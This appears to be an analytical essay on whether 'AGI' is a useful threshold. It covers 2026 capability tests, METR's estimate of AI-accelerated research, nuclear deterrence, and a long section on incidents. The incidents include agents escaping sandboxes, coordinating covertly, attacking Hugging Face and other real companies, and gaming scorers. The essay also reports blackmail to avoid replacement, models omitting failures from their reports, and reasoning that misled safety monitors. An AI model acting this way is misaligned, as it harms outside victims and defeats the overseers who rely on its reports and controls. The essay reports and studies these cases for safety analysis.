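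In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like one thing from far away but has no clear edge once you are inside it. She argues that the term was useful when every real system was far from meeting any definition. Now the best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so two people can agree that AGI is dangerous while thinking of quite different machines.

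She suggests that anyone who expects a sudden change should name the development that would cause it. Fully automated AI research could start an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent mass unemployment, since it could also learn whatever new jobs appeared. AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy or chips could keep running without them. She also lists AI that deserves moral consideration, which would change how we ought to treat it. These developments could happen years apart, which a single date for "AGI" would conceal.

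### Declarations of AGI in 2026

Several people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, which partly tests whether the label matters. In February, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four academics at the University of California, San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they argue that we shouldn't ask more of a machine than of a person. No human knows everything or avoids all mistakes, and Stephen Hawking's physical disability did not make him less intelligent.

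Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first includes holding an adequate conversation, the second gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading models have already reached the first two, which is as much as we ask of almost any human. They add that greater autonomy does not make a system more intelligent, although it makes responsible design more urgent. So even on their account, a system could qualify as AGI without being able to act alone, and we could infer little about the danger from the label.

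For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to make this workable. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

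On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The clause was probably the clearest case in which declaring AGI would have had a direct consequence, and the two companies with most at stake replaced it with fixed dates. They may have had other commercial reasons, but fixed dates are easier to enforce.

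When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Brockman ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said this was his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company did not officially call the model AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived, by criteria it had published a year earlier, but noted that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends.

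A cybersecurity threshold did affect Astra's release. OpenAI had found that the model could reach the "critical" level in the company's safety framework, meaning it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could take these precautions without deciding whether Astra was AGI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the AGI label is no guide to action, but it also shows that the measured level of a particular ability can guide action.

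### How the models did at an ordinary job

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave AI models some of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round of tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded each result against the standard they expect from a colleague, where 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

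A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, since models may earn their points on the easier parts. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it. However, they had already removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch had begun to automate it.

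In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's work in November. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Although all the tasks come from one small research organisation, the results make it hard to argue that these models outperform people at most paid work.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) seems to take a reasonable middle position. Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, calls it "almost" AGI by the standard of most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admits that this standard excludes most actual jobs, in which computer use is only part of the work.

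### What a quiet autumn shows

No sudden catastrophe followed these declarations. How much that should reassure anyone depends on what they expected beforehand and whether they think the systems really were AGI.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI is dangerous as soon as it exists and that the danger begins at some later level. For simplicity, suppose also that the second view implies no catastrophe in the first three months after Astra's release. If the first view implies a 90% chance of catastrophe in that time, three months without one should lower belief in the first view from 50% to about 9% (0.1 / 1.1). If it implies only a 10% chance, belief should fall to about 47%. If the person accepts the 90% figure but thinks there is only an even chance that Astra is AGI, the first view implies a 55% chance of no catastrophe in those months, and belief in it should fall to about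 35%.

The quiet autumn is strong evidence against immediate upheaval from AGI, which few serious writers predicted. MIRI's argument is about superintelligence, and Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070. MIRI and Carlsmith also expect a dangerous planner to behave well until it could win, so a few calm months would not surprise them. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted the same calm, because they expect the effects to take decades. The autumn therefore can't settle the dispute between the two sides. It does count against using "AGI" to name the moment when everything changes, at least for anyone who accepts that Astra or Fable qualifies as AGI.

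### When AI does the research

One reply is that the dangerous moment comes when AI can improve AI without much human help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, since research also needs computing power, money, data from the real world and people willing to try unfashionable ideas. But they concede they could be wrong, and want early warning systems for such an explosion. They add that AGI and self-improvement might arrive at quite different times.

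The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

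The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

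Whether progress explodes depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, so doubling the speed once is not enough. The table compares four invented cases, in which one unit of progress is what a company used to achieve in a year.

| Speed during successive units of progress | Time for 10 units | Time for 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old rate | 10 years | 100 years |
| 1, 2, then 3 times the old rate, where bottlenecks hold it | 4.2 years | 34 years |
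| 1, 2, 3, 4 times and so on | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 times and so on | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

In each of the last three cases, the company is working at twice the old rate during the second unit. A measurement at that point would be the same whether progress was about to level off, keep accelerating or accelerate much more sharply. METR's estimate, if it is roughly right, rules out the first case but doesn't distinguish among the others. Repeated measurements could, provided that benchmark scores remain a fair measure of progress.

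METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Even for people who could see it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So something like the alarm that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for now exists, but the public can't see most of the evidence that would trigger it, and experts can disagree about whether it has already been triggered.

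### A population that could manage without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a threshold that is more concrete than AGI and much harder to reach. She asks when a population of AI systems will be self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, etch chips and build new data centres, using robots that it could also repair and replace. Current systems clearly cannot do this.

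The threshold matters directly for extinction, because an AI that still needed human engineers would not outlast them for long. Today's AGI-like systems would therefore gain nothing by wiping us out, however good they are at mathematics. The threshold matters less for loss of control in general. Cotra notes that AI systems might take over while still using threats or deception to make people do essential physical work for them.

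Reaching this threshold would require people to let AI systems use their abilities. People could decide not to let a model run a power station, even if it were able to. Cotra thinks they would allow this fairly soon, because AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers would race to automate their own work. She expects rules, habits and physical obstacles to delay this by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. In early 2026, she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

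Cotra disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI adoption, and evidence could help to settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades across the economy, while Cotra's argument requires it to be fast only in the industries that build and power AI. Software companies may well automate quickly, but mines and chip factories are harder to automate because a mistake can ruin expensive equipment and new plants take years to build. The number of people needed to keep a chip factory running would be a better guide to this danger than whether a chatbot counts as AGI. Even so, Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable.

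An AI that could out-plan every group of people trying to stop it might be dangerous before it was self-sufficient. This is the hardest of the proposed thresholds to measure, because it depends on how well people are organised and how much help they have from other AI systems. An institution can test whether a model finds weaknesses in software or count the workers at a power station, but it can't safely stage a full contest between a model and humanity. Judgements about this threshold therefore have to rely on smaller contests and on how models behave when they have a chance to evade oversight.

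## How the most capable AI systems have behaved so far

Several AI models had chances to evade oversight in 2026, and some did so. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and no rival state or criminal was involved. The harm was far from catastrophic, but it came from the systems' own behaviour, so it bears directly on whether AI is dangerous in itself.

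### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task is to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret code, or "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack, and many were probably impossible.

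Agents that got stuck found they could leave messages for others in a shared system for installing software. Agents had started doing this during training in May. OpenAI wiped the messages in early July while dealing with an outage, but the managers in charge didn't know that agents were using the system to communicate. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of the company's servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

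Most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

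Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Some agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day the company linked them to the Hugging Face attack. It has since quarantined the internal research model that did most of the damage.

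Investigators infer the agents' motives mainly from chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. These notes may leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour, but in them the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. A few agents refused to take part. Another agent paused because it would be harming a real company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

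### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises from the same outside partner, in which a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

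| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copying user data and deleting records | Carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |
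| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it realised the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, tried eight times to abandon the task, then broke into an outsider's machine | Used up its computing budget |

In July Anthropic judged that these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. It revised that judgement in September, after showing other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems at only about 1% of its steps.

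Anthropic also replayed the run with changes. When it added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model admitted that the target might be real rose from 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

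A false belief explains only part of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. In replays, it took some action against the company 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it.

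Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported another OpenAI incident in September. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

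### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

A handful of incidents can't show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic ran eight of its models in simulations. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Severe harm included breaking into someone else's system, planting a malicious file and deceiving a person. Another used ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by probing the limits of its sandbox.

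| Claude model | Runs with severe harm in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted escape in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm that Anthropic reviewed, the model's notes show that it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. By comparison, the July search found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. That figure doesn't measure the models' tendencies either, because how often a model misbehaves depends heavily on what it has a chance to do, and in most of those runs the models had no easy way to reach the internet.

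A further simulation recreated the Hugging Face attack in simplified form. None of the eight models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). Its training used 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. Because the ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, this is probably the best evidence about a cause of such attacks. It suggests that learning to cheat on small exercises can lead a model to break into other people's systems.

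An earlier experiment suggests that models can do harm even when they think the stakes are real. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model could read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. When Opus 4 had to say whether the situation was real, it tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said it was real and about 7% of those where it said it was a test. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates too apply to a rare kind of situation.

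OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports mixed results from tests for similar problems. In simulated office work, both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they were more likely to not mention that something, such as a missing file, had prevented them from doing the work. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool made these omissions much rarer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card, the document that sets out a model's test results, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better than its predecessor at getting past monitors that read its reasoning.

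### Power-seeking, over-eagerness or a software fault

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) compares the incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. Biddle objects to observers attributing "bad intentions" to computers, and thinks military use under human supervision is more dangerous because it could, for example, involve a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly blames the way companies buy and run their tests, rather than four separate models.

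Faulty containment explains why the behaviour reached real victims. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to ExploitGym, and found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. But faulty containment doesn't explain why the agents behaved that way. OpenAI's agents broke out through previously unknown flaws, and set up their message board again after OpenAI had wiped it. When Anthropic blocked Mythos 5's actions in replays, the model often tried to get round the block.

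Some people see this persistence as early power-seeking. The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and computing power. METR found that, of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were trying to learn about or reach the scorer, and 66 also had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. An AI classified the agents, and METR had no time to check the results closely. OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and sought access that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the power-seeking that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted.

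Other behaviour fits this reading less well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, giving up any chance of passing. One asked another to accept "permadeath". Bostrom's argument is consistent with some of this, because under it an agent has a reason to keep going only while that serves its goal, and many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway. It doesn't explain why agents helped others when they had nothing to gain. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained some models to work in teams, and the habit spread to situations where it didn't belong.

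The agents also appeared to have little interest in deceiving people. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records of commands, but those METR noticed were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond its exercise. These findings are mildly reassuring, but an automatic scorer stands in for human judgement, and an agent that learns to fake evidence for a scorer could use the same skill to deceive people.

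The evidence best fits the third reading, that the agents were over-eager to complete an assigned task. Their worst behaviour usually followed a task that was impossible or that they had failed to solve. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training had rewarded these attempts. Many of these agents had noted that they were going beyond what the user wanted, so "over-eager" is misleading if it suggests that they misunderstood the request. They pursued a passing score, which OpenAI cared about only as a measure of skill.

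A mundane explanation of the incidents doesn't make them harmless, because the argument that AGI is dangerous in itself begins with this kind of mismatch. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

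Further tests could distinguish between these readings. Researchers could give agents tasks they can solve honestly, and leave within reach credentials that would be useless for those tasks but useful later. An over-eager agent should ignore them, while a power-seeking one might take them and keep them after finishing. Researchers could also remove the score, or make it clear that a target is real and off limits, and see whether the behaviour stops. Opus 4.7's replays suggest that it would for some models. The most worrying result would be an agent that hid its access from the people who could revoke it.

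Tracing the behaviour back through training would also help. METR wants independent researchers to ask what motives lay behind such incidents and how training produced them. It spent six days at OpenAI but did not examine how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic has agreed to a longer METR investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

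### What experts expect

Some people who know these systems well fear far worse. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 10%, Biddle reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) adds that his estimate covers a decade and that he considers current models low-risk.

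*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) draws on a wider sample of 2,778 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its figure should not be higher. The difference shows how much such answers depend on wording and on who is asked.

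These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Christiano was talking about takeover and Hubinger about extinction, so their estimates are for different events. Nobody has a record of forecasting either correctly, and building one would take a long time, because several years without a catastrophe would be only slightly better evidence for an estimate of 1% than for one of 10%. The estimates are not independent, because the experts have read many of the same arguments, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose to work in AI safety. The survey also predates every system discussed in this section.

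Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out about a scorer are a fairly exact example, although we can't tell from the attack whether a takeover would come next.

### From these systems to stronger ones

Bad behaviour in current models is better evidence about future models than good behaviour is. The Hugging Face attack shows that current methods can produce agents that knowingly exceed their instructions and work together. More capable agents with the same habits could do more damage. A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how future models will behave, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater awareness of being tested makes this problem worse.

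But more capable models do not always behave worse. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model Anthropic compared, never tried to leave its sandbox in the programming tasks. Training seems to make much of the difference. Anthropic prepared two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them to accept failure when a task was impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left out that training. Concern for the product helped create the flaw, as it did with Uber's disabled brake.

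People can also currently read what agents write before acting, though people may lose this advantage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Yet one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it could not. The model insisted in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. A stronger model might give more convincing excuses.

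None of the incidents tested whether agents could keep power when people were determined to take it back. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents decided to wait, and one posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. The evidence therefore supports the early steps of Carlsmith's argument, about unintended goals and the pursuit of access, but bears very little on his later step from serious damage to permanent disempowerment.

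## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence or start a war by error

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect that the United States and China will not fight a major war over AI. They deter an attack only while each country has second-strike capability, meaning it could still destroy the other's cities after a surprise attack. If AI took that ability away from one of them, the other could threaten it at little risk to itself. Much weaker AI might also help start a war that neither side wanted, by misleading a government during a crisis.

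*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutual assured destruction as a situation in which each side recognises that both have this capability. So deterrence depends on beliefs as well as weapons. A country with well-hidden missiles is still in danger if its rival wrongly thinks it has found them all.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much this capability matters. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now its weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak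 country that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a strong one.

### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

Governments protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in submarines, on trucks that move around, on bombers and in hardened silos. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines have nowhere to hide, and could pinpoint mobile launchers on land. This would require sensor fusion, which means combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, satellite images and radio intercepts, into a reliable estimate of where each weapon is.

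Near-perfect missile defence would stop the victim's missiles after launch. Missile defence is most worrying when combined with a first strike, because a defence that stops nine missiles out of ten would still let through 100 of 1,000, but only about one of the ten that might survive a surprise attack.

An attacker could also target the command systems (radars, satellites, radios, computers and people) through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that autonomous weapons could knock out these systems, and the nuclear weapons themselves, unusually fast. A cyberattack might disable them without an explosion.

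Hendrycks and colleagues call success in disarming a nuclear rival a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish it from a lesser kind of dominance, in which a country has far better conventional forces but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Better drones and factories could produce that conventional lead, but only a strategic monopoly would leave a nuclear power at another country's mercy.

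### Fearon's case for the defender

Fearon doubts that any of these methods would let an attacker, even one with AGI, reliably disarm a well-prepared opponent. The table lists the responses he suggests, each with a danger it could create.

| Method of attack | How the defender could respond | Danger in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and launchers | Decoys, random movements, submarines in large inland lakes | Movements that look like preparations for war |
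| Missile defence | Missiles that change course, undersea drones, bombs smuggled in beforehand | Hidden bombs that someone could find, steal or set off |
| Attacks on command systems | Computers with no outside connection, printed random codes, missiles programmed before launch | Missiles that nobody can call back |

The attacker's basic problem is that it can't practise. People who run air traffic control can learn from millions of flights, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to spoil it. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned at almost the same moment. The attacker could run simulations, and AGI might improve them, but nobody could check the results against a real strike. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

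Hiding is also easier to improve than searching. Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that an opponent can make sensor fusion as difficult as it likes by adding decoys and other deceptions, and that the problem may be too large for any computer. If a commander tosses a coin to decide where a launcher goes next, an AI can't work out the answer in advance, because the information doesn't exist yet. (One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if the oceans did become transparent, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior.)

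Missile defence also can't stop a bomb that arrives by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A bomb could also be smuggled in. Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them to attack airfields, and drug traffickers get large cargoes past governments that spend heavily on stopping them.

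A cyberattack on command systems would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Fearon's main remedy is to keep the important computers physically separate from outside networks, which is called an air gap. People can get this wrong, as when Anthropic's models were mistakenly given internet access in hacking exercises. Armed forces are presumably more careful with nuclear weapons, but Fearon accepts that parts of a command system have to use radio. He expects strong encryption and printed codes to protect those parts.

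### How good a strike would have to be

A very effective attack might still fail to destroy a country's whole nuclear arsenal. Suppose, for illustration, that a country hides 100 warheads in separate places, and an attack has a 0.99 probability of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one warhead survives, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9999 for each.

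Decoys would make this much harder. If the defender added 100 convincing decoys to 100 real warheads and the attacker could hit only 100 of the 200 objects, about 50 real warheads would survive, however accurate the attacker's missiles were.

In practice, the successes and failures would not be independent, because ten warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. In each row of the next table, every warhead still has a 0.99 probability of destruction.

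| How the warheads share their fate | Average number that survive | Chance that any survive | Number that survive if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is separate | 1 | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Ten submarines carry ten each | 1 | 10% | Usually ten |
| All survive or none do | 1 | 1% | 100 |

If a defender's weapons tend to survive or be destroyed together, a completely successful strike is more likely, but a failed one is much worse for the attacker. A breakthrough in tracking could reveal every submarine in a fleet at once, which is the strongest reason to worry about transparent oceans. But a single fault in the attacker's software could save the whole fleet, and without realistic tests the attacker can't easily estimate the chance of such a fault. If its planners calculate a 1% risk of failure, but there is a one-in-ten chance that their model is worthless, the real risk could be as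 high as 11%. The defender's best response is to hide weapons in several very different ways, so that no single discovery exposes them all.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize would have to be before a first strike was worth trying:

V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. Suppose retaliation would kill 10 million people and the fixed cost is negligible. With a 37% chance of success, as in the case of 100 separate warheads, the prize would have to be worth 17 million lives. With a 99% chance, it would have to be worth about 100,000. No plausible prize is worth 17 million lives, but some leaders have accepted losses of about 100,000 in ordinary wars. So the security of a country's weapons matters a great deal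 to deterrence, even when the damage they could do stays the same.

The paper argues that an AGI race is more dangerous than a nuclear stand-off, because the country that comes second would have no credible way to retaliate. It assumes that a country with an obedient AGI would dominate its rivals in every domain, including the nuclear one. Fearon argues against this assumption. If he is right, the losing country could still retaliate with its nuclear-armed submarines.

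### What a superintelligence might find

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon dismisses superintelligence too easily when he asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of. A threat can be hard to conceive of, they argue, without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a danger. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

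The comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. It doesn't show how likely a superintelligence would be to overcome them, and it would apply equally to any other proposed protection. Fearon objects that if we may assume any ability that physics allows, there is no defence against anything, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research by force. Racing to build the machine first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

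He tries instead to identify what a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light, predict a coin toss without the necessary information, or foresee events that depend on countless small interactions. But he admits that these limits are loose. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among our five biggest problems if such an AI existed. Officers and leaders may therefore be more vulnerable than submarines. Rendall and colleagues also expect that a superintelligence could persuade people to do what it wanted, which in their example is to leave it switched on.

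In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. That estimate covers more than disabling rivals' nuclear forces, since the country might also invent other powerful weapons or outgrow the rest of the world economically. North Korea counts against the economic route, because the United States has a vastly larger economy and still can't safely invade it.

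The main uncertainty is probably time. A country that got a sudden lead might act before its rivals had built any decoys or undersea drones. But it would also have to build something itself, such as a huge network of sensors or interceptors, which rivals might notice, and those rivals already have submarines at sea. Fearon's case is therefore strong against an AGI that matches skilled people, and reasonably strong against a superintelligence that has to work through factories and armies. It is weakest against one that could work through hacking and persuasion alone.

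LawAI, a research institute, concludes that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world, but if AGI undermines deterrence, it will be a grave threat to international security whoever wins.

### When fear is enough

Karl Mueller's point that beliefs can matter more than real capabilities also applies to nuclear crises. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a disarming strike, but he accepts that AI could make such a strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that this would make each side more afraid of the other in an intense crisis.

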